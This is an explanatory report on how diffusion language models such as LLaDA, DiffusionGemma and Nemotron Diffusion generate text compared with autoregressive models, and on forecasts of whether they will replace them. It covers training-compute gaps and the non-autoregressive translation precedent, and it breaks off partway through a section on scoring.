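# Could Diffusion Language Models Replace Autoregressive Ones, and How Much Safety Research Would Need Rebuilding?

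## How autoregressive and diffusion language models write text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. It writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Nearly all leading language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Diffusion language models start with blanks or random tokens and turn them into text over repeated passes of the network, choosing several tokens in each pass. Researchers first applied diffusion to text in 2021. Since 2025, companies have released diffusion language models as paid services or free downloads, including Mercury from the start-up Inception, DiffusionGemma, and Nemotron Diffusion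 from NVIDIA.

Diffusion language models are candidates to replace autoregressive models because they are fast. This also matters to safety researchers, who have developed most of their methods on models that write from left to right. How much of that work would have to change depends on how the two kinds of model differ, and they differ less than a reader might expect from their names.

### Writing one token at a time

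An autoregressive model rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token. For a text x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, write it as

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of "the ferry leaves" is the probability that the text starts with "the", times the probability that "ferry" follows "the", times the probability that "leaves" follows "the ferry". This factorization is exact, so a network that predicts the next token well enough can in principle represent any distribution over texts.

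That network is almost always a transformer, a stack of layers in which an operation called attention carries information between positions in the text. At each position the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and mixes in their values, giving more weight to closer matches. In an autoregressive transformer, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions, so the fifth position can draw only on the first five. During training, the network receives a complete text and predicts every next token in a single pass. This works because the mask ensures that no position has access to the token it must predict.

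Writing has no such shortcut, because each token depends on the ones before it. A text of 100 tokens therefore takes 100 passes. Earlier tokens never change and never draw on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same, and the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Yuan and colleagues note that the cache reduces the computation in each pass, but the passes must still run in sequence. The model also can't revise a token it has written, so an early mistake stays in the text and every later token depends on it.

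Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an autoregressive model, this text is part of the computation, since every token in it becomes an input to the tokens that follow. The model runs a fixed number of passes per token, so it usually does more computation on a hard problem by writing a longer chain of thought.

### The network and the order of writing

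Developers of language models choose separately which network to use and in what order to write the tokens. Diffusion is an alternative to writing from left to right, so people who sometimes ask whether it will "overtake transformers" are merging the two choices. The alternatives to the transformer are other networks, such as state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. These models usually write from left to right too.

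Diffusion is a method for training a network and sampling from it, and it can be used with different network architectures, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*. Their example is masked diffusion, which researchers have used with a transformer for text and a state-space model for DNA. Transformers are the dominant choice for diffusion language models, as they are for autoregressive ones. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on a transformer much like that of Meta's Llama 3, but without the causal mask, so each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. If diffusion models replaced autoregressive ones, they would very probably still use transformers.

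### Masked diffusion in training

In every diffusion model, a forward process gradually corrupts the data, and a network learns to reverse the corruption. For images, the forward process adds random noise to the brightness of pixels. This doesn't work directly on tokens because the numbers that identify them are only labels, so token 5,001 is not a slightly altered version of token 5,000. The most common alternative is to replace tokens with a special blank token called the mask.

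One training example goes as follows. The software takes a text and draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token by the mask with probability t, independently of the others. The network receives the damaged text and predicts the original token at every masked position, using whatever has survived on either side. Training penalises it for giving the true tokens a low probability, and divides the penalty by t. With z for the damaged text, the loss for a text x is

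Loss(x) = average over t and z of [ (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | z) ]

where the sum runs over the masked positions only. Dividing by t evens out the rates. At t = 0.5 about half the tokens contribute, and the division doubles their total so that it stands for the whole text.

Readers who know BERT, Google's text-analysis model of 2018, will recognise the exercise. BERT learned to fill in blanks at a fixed masking rate. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a weighted average of such fill-in losses, taken over all masking rates, is a proper training objective for a model that writes. What makes it proper is an inequality:

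−log p(x) ≤ Loss(x)

The left side measures how improbable the model finds the text. An autoregressive model minimises this quantity directly, while a masked diffusion model minimises an upper bound on it. The exact value can't feasibly be computed for a diffusion model because the model's probability for a text combines all the orders in which its tokens could be revealed, and eight tokens revealed one at a time already have 40,320 orders. Nie and colleagues point out that likelihood scores for the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable. Because the diffusion model's score is only a bound, the model may be somewhat better than its score suggests.

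### Four denoising steps

Generation begins with an answer made entirely of masks. In each denoising step, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once. The sampler, the program that runs the network and picks the tokens, keeps the predictions to which the network assigns the highest probability and masks the rest again. Nie and colleagues derive how many to mask from the training process. When the masking rate drops from t to s, the sampler masks a fraction s/t of the new predictions again.

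In an invented example, a sampler writes an eight-token answer in four steps. The prompt asks when one can get to the island, and each word is one token. The masking rate falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The first step predicts all eight tokens, then masks six again (three quarters) and keeps two. The second predicts those six, then masks four again (two thirds) and keeps two more.

| Denoising step | Text after the step | Masks left |
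|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | 8 |
| 1 | □ ferry □ □ □ □ at □ | 6 |
| 2 | The ferry □ □ □ leaves at □ | 4 |
| 3 | The ferry to □ island leaves at □ | 2 |
| 4 | The ferry to the island leaves at noon | 0 |

In the first step, the network also predicted the last word, perhaps "noon" at 20% and "nine" at 15%. These predictions were too uncertain, so the sampler left that position blank until it had filled in the rest of the sentence. It filled in the second "the" after "island", the word to its right, which an autoregressive model cannot do. Four forward passes produced eight tokens, an average of two per pass. But the sampler picks the tokens within each step independently, so two of them may not fit together.

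Samplers measure confidence in different ways. *dLLM*, a tutorial from ICLR Blogposts, lists the probability of the top candidate, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how widely the prediction spreads over the vocabulary. The tutorial warns that high confidence tends to fall on grammatical filler, so a sampler can settle a sentence's grammatical structure before its content. The user also sets the length in advance by choosing the number of masks, and the software discards whatever follows the token that marks the end.

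Plain masked diffusion models do not revise their own mistakes, though popular accounts often say that diffusion models do. Once a token is unmasked it stays, because the forward process only adds masks, so the network never learns to correct a wrong token. Developers have to add revision, either by masking some finished tokens again or by training the network to overwrite them. On MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing, Kuleshov and colleagues report 0.04 for plain masked diffusion. A version with remasking reached 0.40 at 1,024 steps and 0.66 at 4,096, compared with 0.76 for autoregressive generation. More steps improve quality, but at thousands of steps little of the speed advantage would remain.

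### Random tokens instead of masks

In uniform-noise diffusion the forward process replaces tokens with others drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Google DeepMind's team gives the formula in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). At time t a position holds its true token with probability κ, and otherwise a token drawn evenly from all V in the vocabulary:

p(token at i) = κ × [1 if it is the true token, else 0] + (1 − κ) × 1/V

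Here κ falls from 1 for clean text to 0 for pure noise. The damaged sentence might read "walnut ferry to seven island leaves at tax". Nothing marks which tokens are damaged, so the network has to evaluate every position, including the correct ones, and the training loss covers all of them. In exchange, the model can revise its earlier choices, because any token can turn into any other at any step. A "nine" that looked right early on can still become "noon".

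DiffusionGemma refines text in a block called the canvas, which holds 256 tokens. At each step, its sampler computes the entropy of each prediction and accepts tokens, starting with the most certain, until their entropies add up to a limit of 0.1. It replaces the tokens in all other positions with new random ones. The process stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the top predictions have stayed the same for two steps in a row, or after 48 steps. It typically takes about 12 steps.

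An accepted token can still change, but this looks uncommon. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) studies a method that starts on a block before the previous one is complete. In one set-up, on a set of coding problems, about 2% of the tokens in these early blocks (839 of 42,426) changed after first being accepted. In another, about 4% did (1,125 of 26,250).

Besides the canvas tokens, DiffusionGemma passes the network's previous predictions from one step to the next as an extra input, a technique called self-conditioning. A network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. For each position, the software averages the embeddings of all candidate tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and a small additional network processes the result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes the two channels as a row of tokens that a person can print and a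 matrix of numbers that starts at zero. The matrix preserves information that sampling discards, such as the fact that "noon" and "nine" had nearly equal probabilities.

It is not yet clear which type of noise is better. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models train faster and reach better likelihoods, while uniform-noise models work better when generating text in only a few steps and are easier to steer towards a desired property.

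### Noise on the embeddings

Continuous diffusion applies the method used for images to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The software turns tokens into embeddings, adds random noise to them, and trains a network to remove it. At the end of denoising, each embedding is converted back to a token, often the nearest one. Halfway through, the canvas contains only numbers and no definite text.

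A wave of papers on continuous diffusion for language appeared in 2022, but after 2023 almost everyone moved to masks and random tokens. Sander Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on two of the early systems, recounts this history in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). He suspects that an unfavourable early measurement of training efficiency contributed to the shift. Interest revived in 2026 because developers want to generate text in very few steps, and a discrete sampler that settles all tokens in one step has to choose each without regard to the others. A continuous model moves all positions together, so even one step could in theory capture how the words depend on one another.

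The DiffusionGemma team, colleagues of Dieleman, are less hopeful about continuous diffusion. They argue that real tokens fill only a tiny part of the embedding space, and that generation tends to drift into the empty regions, where the nearest token is arbitrary. The newer work disputes that discrete methods perform better, and several of the 2026 papers report that continuous methods match them. But LLaDA, DiffusionGemma and Nemotron Diffusion all use discrete noise, and Dieleman sees no agreed recipe yet for continuous diffusion.

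### Writing block by block

Diffusion over a whole answer has two practical drawbacks. The length is fixed at the start, and the key-value cache no longer works, because with attention in both directions a change to any token alters the keys and values of all the others. Block diffusion answers both by writing blocks from left to right and using diffusion only inside each one. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, state it as the autoregressive formula with blocks in place of tokens:

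p(x) = ∏ over blocks b of p(block b | all blocks before b)

A finished block no longer changes, so the model can cache its keys and values, and it can keep adding blocks until the answer is complete.

Block size determines where a model falls between diffusion and autoregression. A single block as long as the answer gives ordinary diffusion, while blocks of one token give a training loss that equals the autoregressive loss on average. In practice, Arriola and colleagues found that their one-token version still did worse on a standard collection of news sentences, with a perplexity of 25.56 against 22.88 for the autoregressive model (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, and lower is better). They traced the gap to random masking, which leaves only about half the tokens to learn from in each pass and makes the training signal noisier. When they masked every token every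 time, the perplexity fell to 22.88. With larger blocks, the upper bound on the loss also becomes looser.

DiffusionGemma is, as far as the researchers behind *One Block Ahead* (2026) know, the only model that combines blocks with uniform noise. Its cycle has three stages:

1. The network reads the prompt with causal attention and fills the cache.
2. It denoises a canvas of 256 tokens, with attention running both ways inside the canvas and back to the cache.
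3. It reads the finished canvas once more, this time with causal attention, and adds the keys and values to the cache. A fresh random canvas follows.

The model uses the same weights for all three stages. It writes a 2,560-token answer as ten canvases of 256 tokens each, in order from left to right. It can revise tokens only within the current canvas, and it stores finished canvases just as an autoregressive model stores its past output. *Set Diffusion* (2026) criticizes this fixed order because each block has to wait for the one before it and the model cannot fill a gap at an arbitrary place. The paper proposes letting the groups of tokens be anywhere in the text.

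### Starting from an autoregressive model

Developers can train a diffusion model from scratch, as Nie and colleagues did with LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens. Most now prefer to convert a trained autoregressive model by training it further on the denoising task. Conversion changes the network's architecture only slightly. In its experiments, *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) switches the attention pattern from causal to bidirectional and leaves the rest of the transformer architecture unchanged.

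Converting an autoregressive network into a denoiser involves an offset. At position five, the autoregressive network has learned to predict token six, whereas a denoiser has to predict token five. *Dream 7B* (2025) keeps the offset to disturb the inherited weights as little as possible, while other developers train the network to remove it. Researchers also disagree about how to give the network access to later tokens. An early method gradually opened the attention mask to a growing random selection of them. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) argues that a random selection gives the network a misleading context, and favours moving to blocks.

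Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model can require little training, as Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) showed in *BYOD*. They froze every weight of four autoregressive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, opened the attention mask, and trained only small added matrices that made up 4–6% of the final parameters. Each conversion took at most four hours on a single graphics processor. To check that information flowed from later words to earlier positions, they had the models fill a blank with a word that appeared only later in the text, which a causal model could only guess.

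The converted models kept much of the original models' knowledge but lost much of their ability to compose answers. The converted Gemma 2 scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65% for the original. On HumanEval, which tests the ability to write working code, the score fell from 74% to 26%. The small gain on MMLU may partly reflect training data that included similar multiple-choice questions, but the loss in coding is far too large to explain that way. The conversion used very little compute, so these results don't show the limit of what conversion can achieve.

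Google DeepMind used many more training tokens for DiffusionGemma, though still under 10% of the number used for its parent, Gemma 4 26B A4B. At first the parent could not denoise at all. Moderate training was enough to make short answers correct, but long chains of thought kept collapsing into stutters and loops and needed much more. A second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output, raised quality and cut the number of steps. The final weights can still write from left to right when loaded into the original Gemma software, with scores between those of the parent and those of the diffusion mode.

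The table shows how the three best-known open families combine these choices. It follows Kuleshov and colleagues, except for the distinction within LLaDA, which comes from Kuiper and Bagheri.

| | LLaDA | DiffusionGemma | Nemotron Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | masks | random tokens | masks |
| Block size in tokens | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| Starting point | nothing (8B version); autoregressive models (16B and 100B versions) | Gemma 4 | Mistral and Nemotron models |
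| Parameters | 8–100 billion | 26 billion | 3–35 billion |

Some small diffusion models are still trained from scratch, including the new 8-billion-parameter model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). Most larger ones are converted from autoregressive models. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists seven converted models or model families and only one line trained from scratch. A converted model inherits its parent's weights and abilities, so the best diffusion model of a given year may well depend on someone having first trained a strong autoregressive one, which complicates the idea of replacement. The inherited weights also give safety researchers a reason to test their existing tools on converted models before building new ones.

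### Other ways to write out of order

Diffusion is the largest branch of a wider family of non-autoregressive models. Edit-based generators such as Edit Flows build a text through insertions, deletions and substitutions, so its length can change during generation. Groups such as IESL, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, study them alongside masked diffusion. Energy-based generators give a whole text a single score for how implausible it is and search for texts that score low. They avoid choosing tokens in isolation, but the search takes a lot of computation, and turning scores into probabilities would mean summing over every possible text. Neither approach has produced anything comparable to diffusion's commercial service and openly available models, some of which have tens of billions of parameters. Diffusion models are the ones on which outsiders can measure costs and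 test safety methods, and they provide nearly all the evidence about what happens when models stop writing left to right.

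## What would count as overtaking

Diffusion could become a common way to speed up autoregressive models without changing their output, or it could replace them. The first outcome would make little difference to safety researchers, but the second would affect most of their methods. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the outcome, the date and the evidence that would show whether the forecast was right.

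### Four levels of adoption

At the lowest level, a diffusion model serves only as a drafting aid. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main autoregressive model checks them together. As *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) explains, the traditional form is lossless, meaning the finished text provably follows the main model's distribution. The drafter changes only the speed, so tests of what the autoregressive model writes remain valid. Some systems gain more speed by accepting drafts that exact checking would reject. Their output depends partly on the drafter, so they fall outside this level.

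Large open models have already reached it. *DFlash* (2026) introduced a small block diffusion model for drafting, and the *DFlash* code page lists versions for the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, Gemma and gpt-oss families. According to NVIDIA, the serving programs SGLang and vLLM both support them. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) reports that the version for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 raised throughput on a set of coding problems to more than 4.3 times that of the model alone when handling one request at a time.

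At the next level, a laboratory that makes frontier models also offers a diffusion model as its fast product tier. Polymarket, a prediction market, ran a question on whether xAI would release a diffusion language model. Under its terms, which Struct reproduces, an open beta counts as a release and a closed one does not. To count as a product tier, a released model should also be a supported service that customers can rely on. Neither Mercury nor DiffusionGemma meets the test for this level. Inception sells Mercury as a service but has no frontier model. Google has frontier models, but *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls DiffusionGemma experimental, and Google filed the announcement by O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), *DiffusionGemma*, under developer tools.

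The two highest levels need a rule for what counts as a frontier model. A simple rule is to count the best model from each of the five developers ranked highest for text on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The third level requires one of these five models to be a diffusion model, and the fourth requires three. Votes are an imperfect measure of capability, but the ranking is public and a single developer can't easily define it in its own favour. These levels have later dates because planning and training a flagship model takes years.

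| Level | Test | Date | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | A diffusion model drafts for a leading model, and the output follows the leading model's distribution exactly | 31 December 2026 | Public drafter weights and serving code, or the developer's own description |
| Fast product tier | One of the five developers offers a diffusion model as a supported, generally available service | 31 December 2027 | A model card and a price list |
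| One frontier model | On any day up to the date, at least one of the five best models writes by diffusion in its default mode | 31 December 2028 | The developer's documentation and that day's ranking |
| Most frontier models | On the date itself, at least three of the five do | 31 December 2030 | Documentation from three developers and that day's ranking |

Polymarket has a market on a stricter version of the third test. It resolves "Yes" if a diffusion language model holds or shares first place on Arena at any point before the end of 2026. According to Struct, "Yes" traded at about 6 cents on the dollar around June, implying a chance of roughly 6%. Only 71 traders had taken part, with about $2,000 in total volume, so the price is weak evidence.

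### Small blocks, mixed modes and secret architectures

Any model that chooses several tokens together by denoising, and keeps the result without an autoregressive check, should count as a diffusion model, whatever its block size. Block size has no natural cut-off. A model with one-token blocks is autoregressive, DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256, and a developer could choose 4. *TRAC* (2026), a study of diffusion models for translation, points out that even the standard version of LLaDA writes its blocks from left to right. A threshold of, say, 32 tokens would be arbitrary and would encourage developers to choose block sizes that avoid it.

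A model with four-token blocks would still be a much smaller change from autoregression than DiffusionGemma. If it works on one block at a time, it can finish at most four tokens per forward pass, while DiffusionGemma averages about 20. In a 2,560-token answer, a monitor could read 640 finished blocks in order, compared with ten finished canvases from DiffusionGemma. A forecast can count both models as diffusion, but an estimate of how much safety work to rebuild has to account for block size.

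DiffusionGemma can write either autoregressively or by diffusion, and its developers suggest combining the two. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) describes three modes for Nemotron Diffusion: autoregressive, diffusion, and self-speculative, in which one model both drafts and checks the text. The sensible rule is to classify a model by the mode that writes users' text by default, and to use only rankings earned in that mode. If a laboratory earns its Arena score autoregressively and sells the diffusion mode as a cheaper option, the diffusion mode is a fast product tier and doesn't count as overtaking. Self-speculation with exact checking doesn't count either, because it is a drafting aid, even though the same weights draft and check the text.

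TiDAR, an earlier hybrid, is harder to classify. It drafts by diffusion and writes the final text autoregressively, but *DFlash* notes that its output quality is not yet lossless. Exact checking guarantees only that the text follows the checking model's distribution. Training for both jobs has changed that model, so test results for the original autoregressive model do not automatically carry over.

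Secrecy is the most serious obstacle to judging the outcome. Polymarket counts a model as diffusion only if official public documentation clearly identifies it as one. If a laboratory put an undisclosed diffusion model at the top of Arena, the question would still resolve to "No", so the price reflects the chance of a *disclosed* diffusion model in first place. Outsiders could not settle the matter by measuring speed, because an autoregressive model with a good drafter is also fast and can also deliver its text in bursts. Exact drafting leaves no statistical trace in the text, so a closed laboratory could have reached the first level without outsiders knowing.

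For the two highest levels, a model without documentation should count as unknown rather than autoregressive, though consistent statements from several named employees could substitute for documentation. The bias from this rule is probably modest, since a laboratory with a much faster flagship would have good commercial reasons to explain its speed. But if two of the five developers disclosed nothing, the other three would all need to have switched to reach the fourth level.

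### The wager over "Is Attention All You Need?"

The best-known bet on the future of language models ends on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor and later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet on the transformer, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against it. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on that day in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", according to the proposition quoted in *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money market on the outcome.

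The wager's wording does not specify the order in which a model generates text. Rush explained in an interview with Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*) that he took the "No" side because of S4, a state-space model. *Do we need Attention?* (MLSys), the abstract of a talk inspired by an "off-hand wager", likewise contrasts self-attention with state-space models and long-range convolutions, two other ways of moving information through a text.

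Although LLaDA has no causal mask, it can still count as a transformer, as BERT does without one. Another Manifold question, on whether the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will use a transformer-like architecture, defines the term by components such as multi-head self-attention, which diffusion transformers have. If LLaDA's successors led every benchmark on 1 January, Frankle would have the stronger claim to the winnings.

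When Potts asked Rush whether diffusion would count, Rush replied that diffusion and transformers might not be "equivalent things". He was not sure about a model made mostly of self-attention blocks with a diffusion loss, and said he would have to ask Frankle. He seems to have been clearer about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. According to a commenter on Manifold, Rush said that such a model is a transformer if its experts are transformers.

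In 2022, Rush already expected to lose. He argued that developers of very large models avoid major changes because they have to plan years ahead, and that hardware makers then adapt their chips to the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Both arguments are weaker for diffusion, because diffusion models keep the transformer and can start from a trained autoregressive model.

Forecasters favor Frankle to win the wager, but they disagree about how likely he is to win. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance of leading most language benchmarks when the wager falls due. Manifold's market stood at 64% in April 2026. The proposition does not mention models that mix attention with other mechanisms, which may explain part of the gap. Neither number is a forecast about diffusion. Manifold's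 *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, which covers developments through the end of 2026, counts diffusion language models as a new architecture if they are about as good as autoregressive transformers at most tasks and much better in some important respect. It stood at 27% in April 2026, but other new architectures would also count.

### Non-autoregressive translation

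Researchers have tried before to speed up text generation by abandoning left-to-right order. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) generated all the words of a translated sentence in parallel. Their model took 39 milliseconds per sentence, 15.6 times faster than an autoregressive model that took 607 milliseconds while searching over four candidate translations. Without the search, the autoregressive model took 408 milliseconds, which reduces the speed-up to about ten times. Quality fell by 2 to 5 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

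Quality dropped because the model chose each word independently. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a model that picks the two words separately can also write "Danke Dank". Gu and colleagues recovered some of the quality by generating 100 candidates and letting an autoregressive model pick the best, but this cut the speed-up to 2.4 times.

*Fine-Tuning by Curriculum Learning for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports larger speed-ups, of up to 28.9 times, still against a baseline of 607 milliseconds. Nearly all such results came from translating one sentence at a time on a graphics processor, which leaves most of the chip idle when the model writes one word after another.

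In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) changed both how speed was measured and the baseline used for comparison. On three large translation tasks, the non-autoregressive models were 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the standard baseline when translating one sentence at a time. When the processor was given as many sentences as it could hold, the same models ran at 0.1 to 0.2 times the baseline's speed. A model that revises its draft in ten steps does roughly ten times the decoding work, and a full processor has no idle capacity for the extra work.

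Kasai and colleagues then sped up the autoregressive model by moving layers from the decoder to the encoder. The encoder reads the source sentence once, whereas the decoder has to run once for each word of the translation it writes. With twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer, the autoregressive model was 2.7 to 2.9 times as fast as the baseline on single sentences and 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast in large batches. It also scored higher than every non-autoregressive model in that comparison.

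In *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022), Helcl, Haddow and Birch ran a similar comparison on a million sentences, against an autoregressive system optimised for an efficiency contest.

| | BLEU | GPU, one sentence at a time | GPU, large batches | CPU, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised autoregressive system | 55.3 | 16,851 s | 140 s | 500 s |
| Ordinary autoregressive model | 50.5 | over 24 hours | 1,918 s | 9,090 s |
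| Large non-autoregressive model | 47.8 | 7,020 s | 782 s | 7,434 s |

The non-autoregressive model was faster than the ordinary autoregressive one in every timing test, so a paper that compared only those two would have reported a clear success. It beat the optimised system only on single sentences, where the advantage had little value because users already received translations too quickly to notice a delay. Helcl and colleagues concluded that there was no compelling scenario for deploying it. The quality scores were also unreliable. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022) found in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation: A Call for Clarity* that computing BLEU inconsistently could shift results by up to 1.7 points.

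The method failed as a replacement for autoregressive translation. Speed claims for diffusion language models therefore need the same two checks, for batch size and baseline strength. The 4.3-fold gain that LMSYS reports for its drafter was also measured on single requests, though the drafter outperformed the alternatives in every setting LMSYS tested.

### State-space models and mixture-of-experts

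State-space models such as Mamba challenged attention. They keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so the computation for each new token does not grow with the text's length. Developers have since combined them with transformers instead of replacing transformers. Jamba, an early hybrid, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, according to Dubach in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. NVIDIA's open model with 120 billion parameters combines Mamba-2, transformer layers and mixture-of-experts, according to the newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. The research institute Ai2 writes in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) that such hybrids can match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks.

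Mixture-of-experts merged more completely into the transformer, and few people would now describe it as a rival. It replaces one part of each transformer layer and leaves attention and the order in which tokens are generated unchanged, so developers could adopt it without giving up their existing methods. Qwen 3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, and DiffusionGemma's parent model uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion.

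### What base rate follows

None of these three challengers replaced the incumbent; two merged into it and one failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate chances from such small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Applied separately to each outcome, it gives the next challenger an estimated 1 in 5 chance of replacing the incumbent and a 3 in 5 chance of merging into it. For diffusion, merging would mean drafting aids and models that can write either way.

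Three cases barely constrain the true rate. Even if every challenger had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would fail about one time in twenty. The estimate depends just as much on which cases are counted. Adding the transformer, which was itself a challenger when it replaced recurrent networks, makes the record one success in four and raises Laplace's estimate to 1 in 3. Including forgotten architectures that never got far enough to count as challengers would lower the estimate again. The transformer also had a different advantage from diffusion, whose main attraction is speed. Rush recalled that the transformer was useful at once because it considerably improved translation quality.

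Non-autoregressive translation is the closest precedent because it alone changed the order in which text is generated. It is less discouraging than it looks, because waiting time matters far more for a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, than for a short translated sentence. It is also closely related to diffusion language modeling, since one of the models that Kasai and colleagues tested masks its least confident predictions and predicts them again, much as LLaDA does.

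## Comparing the cost of training

In the best-known measurement, a masked diffusion model needed about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. This ratio is called the compute multiple. Estimates from 2026 studies range from 3 to 32, depending on the kind of diffusion, the block size and the scoring method.

Diffusion models need more compute to train because they learn less in each step, though the steps themselves take about as long. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small masked diffusion model took 113.0 minutes to train, 4.7% longer than the 107.9 minutes a small autoregressive model took for the same number of steps on the same hardware. Masking leaves diffusion models fewer tokens to learn from in each step, and Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive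 in Data-Constrained Settings*, suggest that having to learn to predict tokens in many orders instead of one also slows them down. Uniform noise is harder still, according to von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, because the network must also work out which tokens are wrong.

### How an equal-compute study works

Researchers train models of several sizes, each with the same budget of arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with twice the parameters can train on only half as much text. The best size is large enough for the model to make use of all its text, but small enough that the budget still covers enough text.

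*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind for diffusion. Loss is −log p per token of unseen text, with natural logarithms. At a budget of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, the autoregressive models had losses of 2.512 with 206 million parameters, 2.456 with 472 million and 2.468 with 1.68 billion. The minimum of a parabola fitted to such points gives the lowest loss achievable at that budget.

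Repeating this at several budgets gives a series of best losses, which fall close to a straight line when both loss and compute are on logarithmic scales. The line is a power law:

L = a × C^−α

C is the training compute, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. The exponents are small, so a modest difference in loss can take several times the compute to make up. At α = 0.0618, for example, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. Researchers calculate the compute multiple by choosing a loss, finding the compute each kind of model needs to reach it, and dividing one by the other.

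### The 16-fold figure and its successors

The 16-fold figure comes from *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, a 2024 paper by several of the researchers who later built LLaDA. They compared masked diffusion over the whole text with autoregressive models of similar design, and scored the diffusion models by the upper bound on the loss.

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 16-fold compute figure for masked diffusion and extended the method to other kinds of diffusion. The masked diffusion figure fell to about 14 when they stopped dividing by the masking rate t during training, which makes the training signal less noisy. Uniform noise needed about 23 times the autoregressive compute. Eso-LM, a hybrid that restricts attention between tokens so that it can use a key-value cache, needed about 32 times.

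Continuous diffusion long had a worse reputation because the developers of Plaid, an early model, had measured a 64-fold gap. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Plaid with the same transformer design as the discrete models and tested it on the same data and budgets. The gap fell to 20-fold with self-conditioning and 27-fold without it. They also measured gaps of 14-fold for masked diffusion and 22-fold for uniform diffusion, close to the figures from Sahoo and colleagues.

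These numbers don't reliably rank the kinds of diffusion against each other, because each kind has its own upper bound on the loss and nobody knows how far each bound lies above the true loss. The ranking can also change away from the studied optimum. Many developers train a small model for longer than the optimum because it will be cheaper to run, and Yang and colleagues found that continuous diffusion overtakes masked diffusion in that regime.

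### Exact scoring and smaller blocks

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that the 16-fold figure describes a kind of model that developers have mostly stopped building. They trained about 1,700 models of ten types, with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters, at five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The work took about 136,000 hours on NVIDIA's B200 processors. They kept the dataset and most settings of the 2024 study, and with the old scoring method they got a similar multiple, 17.8.

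Their first change was to the scoring. The upper bound averages over all the orders in which a model could reveal the tokens, including many that no sampler would use. A method called DUEL scores the model in the order it would actually follow. The software starts with a fully masked text and finds the position where the network is most confident. It records the probability of the true token there, reveals that token, and moves on to the next position. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the positions in the order of revealing, the probability of the text is

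p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(token at σᵢ | tokens at σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁)

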